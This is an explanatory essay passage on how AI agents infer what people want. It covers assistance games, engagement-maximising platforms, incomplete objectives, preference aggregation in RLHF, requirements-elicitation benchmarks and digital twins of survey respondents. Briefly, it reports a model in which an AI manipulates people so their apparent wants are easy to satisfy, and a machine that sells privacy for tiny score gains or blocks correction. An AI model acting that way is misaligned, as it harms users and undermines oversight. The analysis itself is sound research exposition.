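$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$$

Now suppose we subtract 1 for the time and annoyance of a question. If her answer is always right, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it is right 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, still more than 4. If it is right only 70% of the time, even an answer of "B" just makes the two designs equally likely, so asking gains the agent nothing and loses 1. OpenAI describes Astra as asking when the answer could change the result, which roughly follows this reasoning.

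The calculation also shows a limit of assistance games. Whether the agent should ask, and how far it should trust the reply, depends on how reliable the receptionist is about her own needs. That reliability is part of her planner, so the agent again has to make an assumption about it, and a badly wrong assumption can leave the agent confident in the wrong answer. Assistance games still improve on inference from a fixed record, because an agent that tracks its own uncertainty can choose what evidence to collect.

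An agent that acts on people can also change the evidence about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. In their model, a machine that is uncertain what someone wants can sometimes raise its expected reward by changing her so that her apparent wants are easy to satisfy.

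### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what follows if many users resemble the woman with poor self-control. They imagine a platform whose operators want to benefit users but can observe only how long they stay. Their model therefore separates mistakes in inferring what users want from the problem of companies that profit from wasting people's time.

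The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say one needs. After each video, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self starts another before the thoughtful self can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content, as with potato chips. The thoughtful self gets an average value of $v$ from each video while her interest lasts, and after each one there is a probability $q$ that she is still interested. Watching a video uses time that would be worth $W$ to her elsewhere. If she visits at all, her expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of videos $T$ are

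$$S = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The first term of each formula covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she keeps watching on impulse after she has had enough. If $S$ would be negative, her thoughtful self foresees this and stays away.

Take $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, so that she wants ten videos on average.

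| Moreishness ($p$) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

If the platform maximises the number of videos she watches, it will set the moreishness to 5/6, where she gets nothing from her visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can vary only the moreishness. If the platform raises it slightly more, its most engaged user suddenly quits.

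More engagement can also mean that she benefits more. With no moreishness, raising $q$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles both the number of videos she watches and her benefit. A platform that sees only longer sessions can't tell whether it has improved its videos or made them harder to stop watching.

Engagement can also mislead without any weakness of will. Content can keep people longer because each part is less valuable, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. An AI assistant that took twenty messages to change an appointment would look more engaging than one that took two, though every user would prefer the second. Engagement is a good guide only under stricter conditions, such as when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value.

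Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out which case it is in. It can survey users after sessions of different lengths to see whether longer ones left them happier. It can count how many people visit at all, since content that is too hard to stop watching drives some people away while the rest stay longer. It can also insert a break, after which people who still want to watch will carry on and those who were watching on impulse will often leave.

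The deliberately simple model assumes that the videos are statistically alike and independent of one another, and that users can predict how a visit will go on average. The result is a proof that a well-meaning platform could make its users worse off by giving them more of what they choose. Finding out how often this happens requires measurements of real products.

### Leaving privacy out of the score

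A machine could understand people perfectly and still serve them badly if it was given an incomplete objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose score covers only some of them. In the model, improving one attribute uses resources that could have gone to another.

Suppose the clinic's agent has ten units of effort to divide among the booking program's speed, ease of use and privacy. The clinic values all three, but each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. One simple formula for the value of an attribute at level $x$ is $1 - 2^{-x}$. The clinic's score includes speed and ease of use but leaves out privacy. A negative level of privacy means the program actively gives privacy up, for example by selling appointment data to pay for faster servers.

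| Speed | Ease | Privacy | The agent's score | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | 1.97 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 8 | −6 | 1.99 | −61.01 |

At first the incomplete score works well, because the program had more privacy than it needed and was too slow. After that, the agent gains a few hundredths of a point while the clinic loses almost everything. Someone who checked the program early would conclude that the score was good.

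Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove when this is disastrous: the machine must push its score as high as it can go, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or as bad as you like. Diminishing returns and limited resources together will usually ensure the last condition. In their example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Whichever two they include in the score, the total value eventually falls below its starting point.

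These conditions do not always hold. If the agent could neglect privacy but not sell it, the damage would stop at the moderate loss in the third row. The clinic would lose nothing from moving all ten units of effort to speed if each unit were worth the same wherever it went. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry most about missing attributes that can get very bad, such as the safety of patients' records.

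Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the clinic can use an incomplete score as long as it can keep revising the score. At each stage, it should score the attributes where another unit would do the most good. In the first row of the table, an extra unit of speed is worth 0.125 and an extra unit of privacy only 0.008, so the clinic should score speed and ease. Once all three are at about 3.3, an extra unit of each is worth the same, and the clinic should stop. If privacy had already fallen to zero, the clinic should score only privacy for a while.

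The guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources, takes small steps compared with the time between corrections, and doesn't prevent people from correcting it. A machine that could destroy a lot of privacy for a tiny gain in speed might do damage before the first correction, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the machine can hold the unscored attributes constant, every gain in its score is a real gain. If people also correct it regularly and make a suitable choice of what to score at each step, the process reaches the best possible outcome.

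So a short list of needs can be enough if people keep changing it, even if nobody can ever list them all. The clinic still has to notice which attribute now matters most. The receptionist will notice a slow program within a minute, but she may never find out that it is selling her patients' data.

### One program for many people

Most software has more than one user, and the users want different things. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when at least two people can rank three or more options in any order, no rule for combining their rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must agree. The order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result.

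Companies that train a model on pooled human ratings are also combining rankings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the raters' comparisons to fit a function that gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank the answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks them by how often each one wins against the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a function flexible enough to give each answer any score.

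The Borda count violates Arrow's second condition. Suppose five of the clinic's staff rank three calendars. Three put the week view first, the day view second and a plain list last. The other two put the day view first, the list second and the week view last.

| Calendar | Wins against week view | Wins against day view | Wins against list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week view | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
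| Day view | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| List | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The day view wins, even though most of the staff prefer the week view, which would have won if nobody had proposed the list. With a language model, the options are the answers the company happened to show its raters, so adding a poor answer that nobody prefers can change which good answer ranks first.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three supporters of the week view pretended to like the day view least, the day view's average would fall to 40%, and the week view would win with 60%.

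Another problem is that comparisons record which option people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If seeing this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and 20% better off by 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units. But four out of five users prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns from their comparisons to leave it out.

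Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the ordinary method ranks options correctly by average benefit if people's individual departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every option, and that pattern isn't too unusual. This condition might roughly hold for small differences in writing style, but it doesn't hold for information about Pell Grants, because that information matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to others.

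A company can avoid Arrow's theorem by asking people how much each option matters to them, not just how they rank the options, and adding up the benefits. But it then has to decide whether one person's rating of 10 equals another's, and people can exaggerate. The theorem also assumes that people could rank the options in any order, which may not be true in practice. If everyone has a favourite font size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it, the median favourite would beat any other size in a majority vote.

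Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model should at least detect when people disagree. Their method learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless, with no labels showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary scoring model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. A version of the new method that used the low end of each answer's range did so in 13%, and it was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. A model can therefore detect disagreement that nobody labelled, but a company must still decide whose judgement should prevail.

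Often the best solution is to meet each person's preferences individually instead of combining them. An AI agent that writes software cheaply could give each staff member the calendar they like, and a chatbot could mention Pell Grants only to students who might qualify. This works for anything that people can use separately. But the clinic has only one appointment book, and its rule for who gets the last slot of the day has to be the same for everyone who phones.

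## Experiments in which AI systems find out what software should do

An agent has to find out that the clinic needs a rule for the last slot of the day before it can program one. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether AI systems can discover such requirements. In most of the experiments, an AI questions a person, or another AI playing a person, and the researchers count the requirements it uncovers.

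### Why it is hard to decide what to build

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986) that the hardest part of making software is deciding precisely what to build. Better tools had removed many other difficulties, such as having to write in machine code, but he did not expect them to remove this one. He also thought that clients can't specify a program completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended showing them prototypes early. AI agents make prototypes much cheaper. The receptionist could try five booking programs in an afternoon, which no small clinic could have paid for in 1986.

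Trying things out might be unavoidable, for a reason the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber gave in their 1973 paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They contrasted chess problems, which you can state completely before you start solving them, with "wicked" problems such as street crime, where people learn what the problem is by trying to solve it. The clinic's problem is a little like this. It seems to be a lack of ways to book, until the clinic adds online booking and the phone stays just as busy. Rittel and Webber also thought that every attempt at a wicked problem has lasting consequences, since a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it. Changes to software are usually easier to undo. The clinic can go back to its paper diary, although it can't reverse a leak of patients' details.

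The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that documents could ever replace the people who built a program. In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), he argued that the builders' understanding matters most, including how the program relates to the world outside, why each part is the way it is, and how it could change. He described a team that took over another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The team had full documentation and advice from the original group, but it still proposed extensions that would have ruined the design, and the original programmers saw this at once. Something similar could happen at the clinic if one agent interviewed the receptionist and another maintained the program a year later with only the code and a list of requirements. The second agent might mistake the slot that stays empty every morning for a bug and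 fill it.

### An interview at the clinic

Analysts usually start by interviewing people about what the software should do. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes four steps: the analyst decides whom to interview and what to find out, holds the interviews, writes up the results, and reconciles what different people said. Many interviews mix prepared questions with follow-ups.

Follow-up questions matter because people seldom mention everything the first time. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) sorts 146 questions from real interviews by their apparent purpose. Some probe the last answer, return to something the person skipped, or clear up a vague word. Others check the interviewer's understanding, suggest a preference for the person to accept or reject, ask what else might work, or change the subject.

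The receptionist's stated wish is a program that lets patients book appointments online. She hasn't mentioned three things that would affect its design.

| What she hasn't mentioned | A question that would reveal it | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Some older patients have no mobile phone | "Who books with you now but couldn't get a text message?" | Let patients confirm a booking without a mobile, and let staff book for them |
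| She puts brothers and sisters in the same slot on purpose | "When did two patients last have the same slot?" | Block double bookings by patients, but let her make one |
| Some couples share an email address | "Who else might read a message you send to a patient?" | Leave the reason for the visit out of messages |

The second question works because it is about a real occasion. If the analyst asked her whether the program should prevent double bookings, she would surely say yes, and the program would then reject bookings for every family she normally fits in together.

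None of these questions would uncover the need behind the request. To find it, the analyst has to ask what online booking is for and, if it is meant to reduce phone calls, what people are calling about.

Shen and colleagues also collected 14 mistakes that interviewers make when they follow up an answer or frame a question. They include using jargon, asking about several requirements at once, leaving a contradiction unquestioned and expecting the person to supply the solution. For example, a receptionist who has never heard the term "role-based access control" may say yes to be safe when asked if she needs it.

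### Can a chatbot conduct the interview?

Korn and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, conduct 33 interviews by text. The interviewees, mostly computer science students, read a description of a business and then played its owner. The business was either a hair and nail salon that needed software for appointments and staff schedules, or three ski resorts. The researchers had drawn up 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts. With a three-sentence prompt, GPT-4o fully uncovered 61% of the requirements and partly uncovered another 13%. With a much longer prompt that included interviewing guidelines, it made slightly fewer mistakes and wrote better summaries, but uncovered fewer requirements.

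The human comparison came from an earlier study of 18 interviews by university students with some training in avoiding common mistakes. Raters filled in much the same questionnaire for the chatbot and the students, and the chatbot made about as many mistakes as the students. It focused more on which features mattered most and was more likely to end with a summary. The comparison doesn't cover how many requirements the students uncovered, and students with a little training are an easier standard to meet than the professionals who do this job.

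With the short prompt, about 60% of the chatbot's questions built on the interviewee's answers or brought in new ideas. Such questions can help people, but they can also steer their answers. When the chatbot asked one interviewee to describe how a customer would make a booking, the interviewee wasn't sure and asked for help. The chatbot then wrote out the steps, so anything the interviewee approved after that was partly the chatbot's idea.

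Shen and colleagues compared single questions instead of whole interviews. They hired four interviewers, each with at least two years in the software industry, to ask people how they choose an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. GPT-4o then read part of a conversation and wrote the next question. Online participants rated 20 questions by GPT-4o and 20 by the interviewers on a six-point scale, without knowing which were which. GPT-4o's questions averaged 5.0 for relevance, 5.1 for clarity and 4.8 for encouraging informative answers, compared with 4.8, 4.9 and 4.6 for the interviewers' questions. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

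The interviewers had to think of their questions during a live conversation, so a second experiment was fairer to people. GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience each wrote questions meant to avoid a particular mistake. In 87 of 128 pairs (68%), raters thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better. This is good evidence that a 2024 model could write questions that look as good as a trained person's. But the experiment included only one analyst, and nobody asked the interviewees the new questions, so it can't show whether those questions would have uncovered more.

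The analyst also checked 30 of the original interviewers' questions for mistakes and judged that the interviewers had failed to look for alternatives in every one. That is a harsh standard for a single question, but at the clinic this mistake would mean missing the option of reminder texts.

### A client who volunteers nothing

Newer models did much worse on a harder test. For *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 short requests for websites by removing details from fuller descriptions. Three doctoral students listed the missing details, a total of 632 implicit requirements, or about six per website. An OpenAI model plays the client and reveals details from the list only when the interviewer asks a relevant question. The interviewer can ask up to 20 questions, one per turn.

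Jin and colleagues tested seven models with and without instructions to reason step by step before each question.

| Model | Turns | Requirements uncovered | Turns, with reasoning | Requirements uncovered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |
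| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |

GPT-5.2 used almost all of its turns but uncovered, on average, fewer than one of the roughly six requirements for each website. Reasoning helped the models ask useful questions sooner, but most also stopped sooner, so they didn't reliably uncover more. The share of requirements uncovered ranged from 27% for dashboards, which display data, to 5% for online shops.

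Each of the seven models uncovered 1% or less of the requirements about visual style. This is probably due more to the questions they asked than to any inability to understand taste. Instructing them to ask about appearance might fix part of the problem.

Jin and colleagues also report that questions exploring new topics worked better than questions clarifying an earlier answer. This finding is less certain, because their question counts don't match their averages. Twenty turns in each of 101 interviews would make about 2,000 questions for GPT-5.2, but they list only 437.

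GPT-4o's 74% and GPT-5.2's 13% come from tests too different to show that OpenAI's models have got worse at interviewing. Korn and colleagues counted broad requirements, and their interviewees could volunteer anything they had just read. Jin and colleagues counted specific details, and their simulated client replies that it doesn't care when asked about something that isn't on the list. Most real clients would probably be somewhere in between. Jin and colleagues also didn't have human analysts conduct the same interviews, so it is hard to know how bad 32% is.

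### Requirements that nobody stated

An AI can also look for needs in conversations that people have already had. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) used twelve interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. In each, employees spent about an hour telling a human interviewer how they worked and what slowed them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts and a description of the company's software, then proposed "latent requirements", meaning software that could plausibly help although nobody had asked for it. For example, one interviewee wanted to see information about analysts' performance in one place. The model proposed a program to transcribe recordings of the analysts' calls and screen them, because checking them by ear took two hours per analyst each month.

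Two experts from the company, neither of them an author, rated how much time 104 of these proposals would save. One expected savings from 73% of them and the other from 77%. They agreed on individual proposals less often than these totals suggest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One expected a large saving from 27% of the proposals and the other from 57%. In about half of their comments, the experts said that a proposal lacked technical detail. In others, they pointed out that the company's tools couldn't do what the model assumed, or that the job didn't need AI.

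The experts rated ideas, so the 75% is the share of suggestions that were promising, not the share of needs that a program has met. Software that saves one person work can also make things worse for someone else. A manager might be glad to stop listening to recordings, but the analysts might not want software judging every call they take. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition should also cover whether the people affected would accept the software.

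The same model sometimes mistook a description for a request. In its best setting, it found every requirement that people had stated, but about a quarter of the 22 requirements it listed were not requests. Most such errors came from treating a mention of manual work as a wish to automate it. If the receptionist mentioned that she writes the next day's list by hand, a model might conclude that she wants a program to do it, even though writing the list may be how she remembers who is coming.

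Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, tested models on other kinds of written record. Five small models from 2023 and 2024 sorted app reviews. A perfect score was 1, and both missed and false labels lowered the score. The best model scored 0.74 at separating feature requests, bug reports and other comments, but no model scored above 0.55 at recognising which quality a review was about, such as speed or ease of use. When the models turned 90 reviews into specifications, they sometimes invented requirements that no user had mentioned. Larger current models, which the experiment didn't include, would probably do better.

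Another experiment in the same paper bears on Naur's argument. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 searched more than 80,000 chat messages by developers of the programming language Rust for discussions related to nine of the project's goals. When GPT-5.5 looked for messages about a goal's implementation plan, up to 91% of its top five results were relevant. For the goals themselves, which are more abstract, the best figure was 73%. The models' explanations of the connections averaged a little over 4 out of 5. So a model can recover some of the reasons behind a program if its builders discussed them in writing, but a clinic's reasons for keeping a slot free are more likely to have been discussed only in conversation.

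### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

A coding agent usually starts with a written request and has to decide whether to ask anything. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests that people leave information out of such requests because they don't realise it matters or aren't sure what they want. One question is enough to learn about the shared email addresses if the receptionist just didn't think to mention them. But she may never have considered who should be able to cancel an appointment, in which case the question may prompt her to decide.

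Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask questions when they need to in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half of them software repairs and half database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another has contradictory instructions about what administrators may do. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who helps only if the question targets one of the gaps. The table shows how many tasks each model completed within three attempts.

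| Model | Software, with all the facts | Software, when it had to ask | Database, with all the facts | Database, when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |

The models could do most of the tasks once they had the facts, so their main weakness was failing to notice what they didn't know. On the software tasks, no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps. The GPT models tended to start work without asking questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved about a third of the gaps, but only 26% of its questions were relevant to a gap, and a real colleague would soon be annoyed by the rest.

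The pass rates make the agents look worse than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently noticed each of four gaps 80% of the time would find all four in only about 41% of tasks. Trinh and colleagues also selected tasks that agents could almost never pass without asking, whereas for many everyday requests a sensible guess is often right.

One result supports Rittel and Webber. When Claude could ask questions but couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once Claude had started work, so an interview beforehand would probably have missed them. There is also some evidence that models can learn to ask better questions. After Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for well-aimed questions, it passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from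 one kind of task to the other.

How much asking helps depends on what the request leaves out. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) used vaguer versions of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Agents that could interact with a simulated user performed up to 74% better than agents given only the vague request. In HiL-Bench, the benefit could be much larger, because agents had almost no chance of passing without the missing facts.

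GPT-6 Astra was included in a more recent test, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test's 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers where several of the researchers work. Each job was for new software and had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the program without further help. A separate run of the same agent, starting from the same conversation, answers roughly five questions about what the client wanted.

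Astra's programs passed every check in 67% of the tasks, and its answers about the client's wishes scored 87.5%. Claude Opus 5 came second, with 63% of the tasks and 84.0% on the questions. The weakest of the nine models passed 39% of the tasks. Models that scored higher on the questions also delivered more working programs (a correlation of 0.89). This doesn't prove that identifying the client's wishes caused the success, because a more capable model would be better at both.

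These results are far better than the ones from HiL-Bench, partly because the models are newer. Li and colleagues also gave their agents an easier decision by telling them to ask about critical details before starting, so the agents didn't have to realise by themselves that something was missing. The agents also had to finish asking before they wrote any code, but real clients don't reveal all their requirements at the start. In the original conversations that revealed further requirements, about 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest came up later, perhaps after the client had seen some of the work.

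### Clients who already know what they want

Simulated clients make these experiments cheap and easy to repeat, but each experiment starts with a complete list of requirements that the AI only has to recover. The receptionist has no complete list, because she will form some of her preferences only when she sees a screen.

She also has needs that an experimenter might not think of. If the writer of a simulated clinic forgot about backups, an agent that asked about them would waste a turn in the test by Jin and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues would count the question as irrelevant. Li and colleagues avoided inventing needs by working from real conversations, but they used GPT-6 Astra to identify the requirements in them. Astra then came first on the resulting test, which could be missing needs that Astra tends to overlook, even though two people with industry experience cross-checked the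 tasks.

Jin and colleagues tested their simulated client against people by replaying the questions from 33 interviews and comparing its answers with the original ones. The client revealed a requirement in 8% of the cases where the interviewee had not, and withheld one in 13% of the cases where the interviewee had revealed it, which is reasonably close agreement. But 15 of the interviews were about a salon and 18 about ski resorts, the same numbers as in the study by Korn and colleagues, so the interviewees were probably students playing business owners. A student who has only read a description of a salon can't recall actual problems from running it.

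Simulation can also make the AI look worse than it would be with a real client. Real people volunteer information, and they can point at things. An agent could show the receptionist two layouts and ask which she would rather use. Her choice is likely to reveal more about her taste than any question about visual style would, but the tests by Jin and colleagues don't allow this because they are limited to conversation.

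Ratings avoid the problem of the finished list, but the raters have to imagine the result. The experts at eSentire imagined programs, and the people who judged GPT-4o's questions imagined the answers. Researchers could measure use instead by having an AI interview the staff of twenty clinics and a professional analyst interview the staff of twenty others. The same coding agent could then build all forty programs, and after six months the researchers could count the calls each clinic still had to answer. Some clinics might be best off without a booking program. An interviewer who talked the receptionist at such a clinic out of her request would do very well in this experiment, but would score close to zero on a test that counts the requirements of the program she asked for.

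## Experiments on predicting what one person would choose

An agent building a booking program needs the receptionist to answer dozens of small questions, but she is busy with patients. If a model could predict her answers well enough, the agent could use those predictions instead. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. It is usually a language model that is given a lot of information about one real person and then used to predict that person's answers to new questions.

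### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer first interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games. Each twin was a language model that answered the same questions using that person's interview transcript.

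The repeat was necessary because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it seems unfair to expect a model to be more consistent with a person than she is with herself. Park and colleagues therefore divided the model's accuracy by the person's consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of her answers that the model matches}}{\text{share of her answers that she repeats}}$$

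*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the original experiment's well-known 85% figure is normalised. Twins given only demographic facts scored about 70%.

Suppose the receptionist answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. A model that matches 68 of her original answers gets 32 wrong, but its normalised score is 68/80, or 85%. She changed only 20 answers, so her inconsistency can't account for all of the model's errors. At least 12 of them were on questions she answered the same way both times.

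A normalised score can exceed 100%. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of picking a calendar's week view and a 40% chance of picking its day view each time she is asked. She will repeat her previous answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always picks the week view will be right 60% of the time. Dividing 60 by 52 gives a normalised score of 115%. The measure therefore favours the model most when people form their preferences on the spot.

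A late-2026 revision of the paper reports the unadjusted figures first and uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table covers the 150 General Social Survey questions left after Park and colleagues removed 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions. The last column divides each average by the participants' average consistency.

| Source of the answers | Correct | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
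| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer gets a normalised score of 75% without any knowledge of individuals. It's therefore more informative to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The best twins in the table closed about two thirds of the gap, and the twins with demographic facts closed hardly any. So the interviews and surveys clearly gave the model some information about individuals.

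They were no help in the games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and using the average choice as the prediction for everyone missed by 0.28. The participants' choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21 on average. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. If so, a twin might be better at predicting what the receptionist says about a program than whether she will use it.

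Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, and they prominently report the failure in the games.

### The same people, new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans, who each spent about 2.4 hours on 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first LLM simulations of these participants, called digital twins, were 71.7% accurate on questions held back for testing. That is about 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

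In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test by inviting the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to online privacy. They compared people's responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes. The accuracy score gives credit for near misses, so if a person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins distinguished people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones.

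| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, within the margin of error. The answers helped the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and a model with all their answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order.

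The twins' errors also followed patterns. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' did. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers indicated more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, less objection to companies using algorithms to hire staff, and less viewing of Netflix and TikTok.

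When a question had a correct answer, the twins also tended to give it even if the person did not know it. Their choices matched published research in a well-known experiment on defaults, which shows that people tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. The well-known result was probably in their training text, so a twin's success on a classic experiment is poor evidence that it models the person well.

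These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose best-informed twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about that person 64% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1, the model Peng and colleagues mainly used, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and other models and found no improvement. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result on the same dataset. Among the alternatives it tested that read a person's full answers, none beat GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, in both rounds of testing.

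The questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey and an interview on related subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about things the original 500 questions hardly covered. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting for a task about fitness. A twin built from a hundred of the receptionist's decisions about calendars might therefore predict the next one well, while a twin built from data on her personality and politics might do little better than a stranger.

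### Twins that miss a change of mind

The Pew Research Center built AI twins of several thousand members of its US survey panel. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 11.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. The two models also gave different answers for the same people. Every GPT-5.1 twin answered that it was dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of the Claude twins and 69% of real adults.

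These errors are measured across the whole population, so they can hide errors about individuals. If people are split evenly between two designs and every twin picks the wrong one, the totals will still be perfect. But a large error in the total proves that many individual twins were wrong. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of twins said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. At least 56% of the twins must have answered differently from the people they represented.

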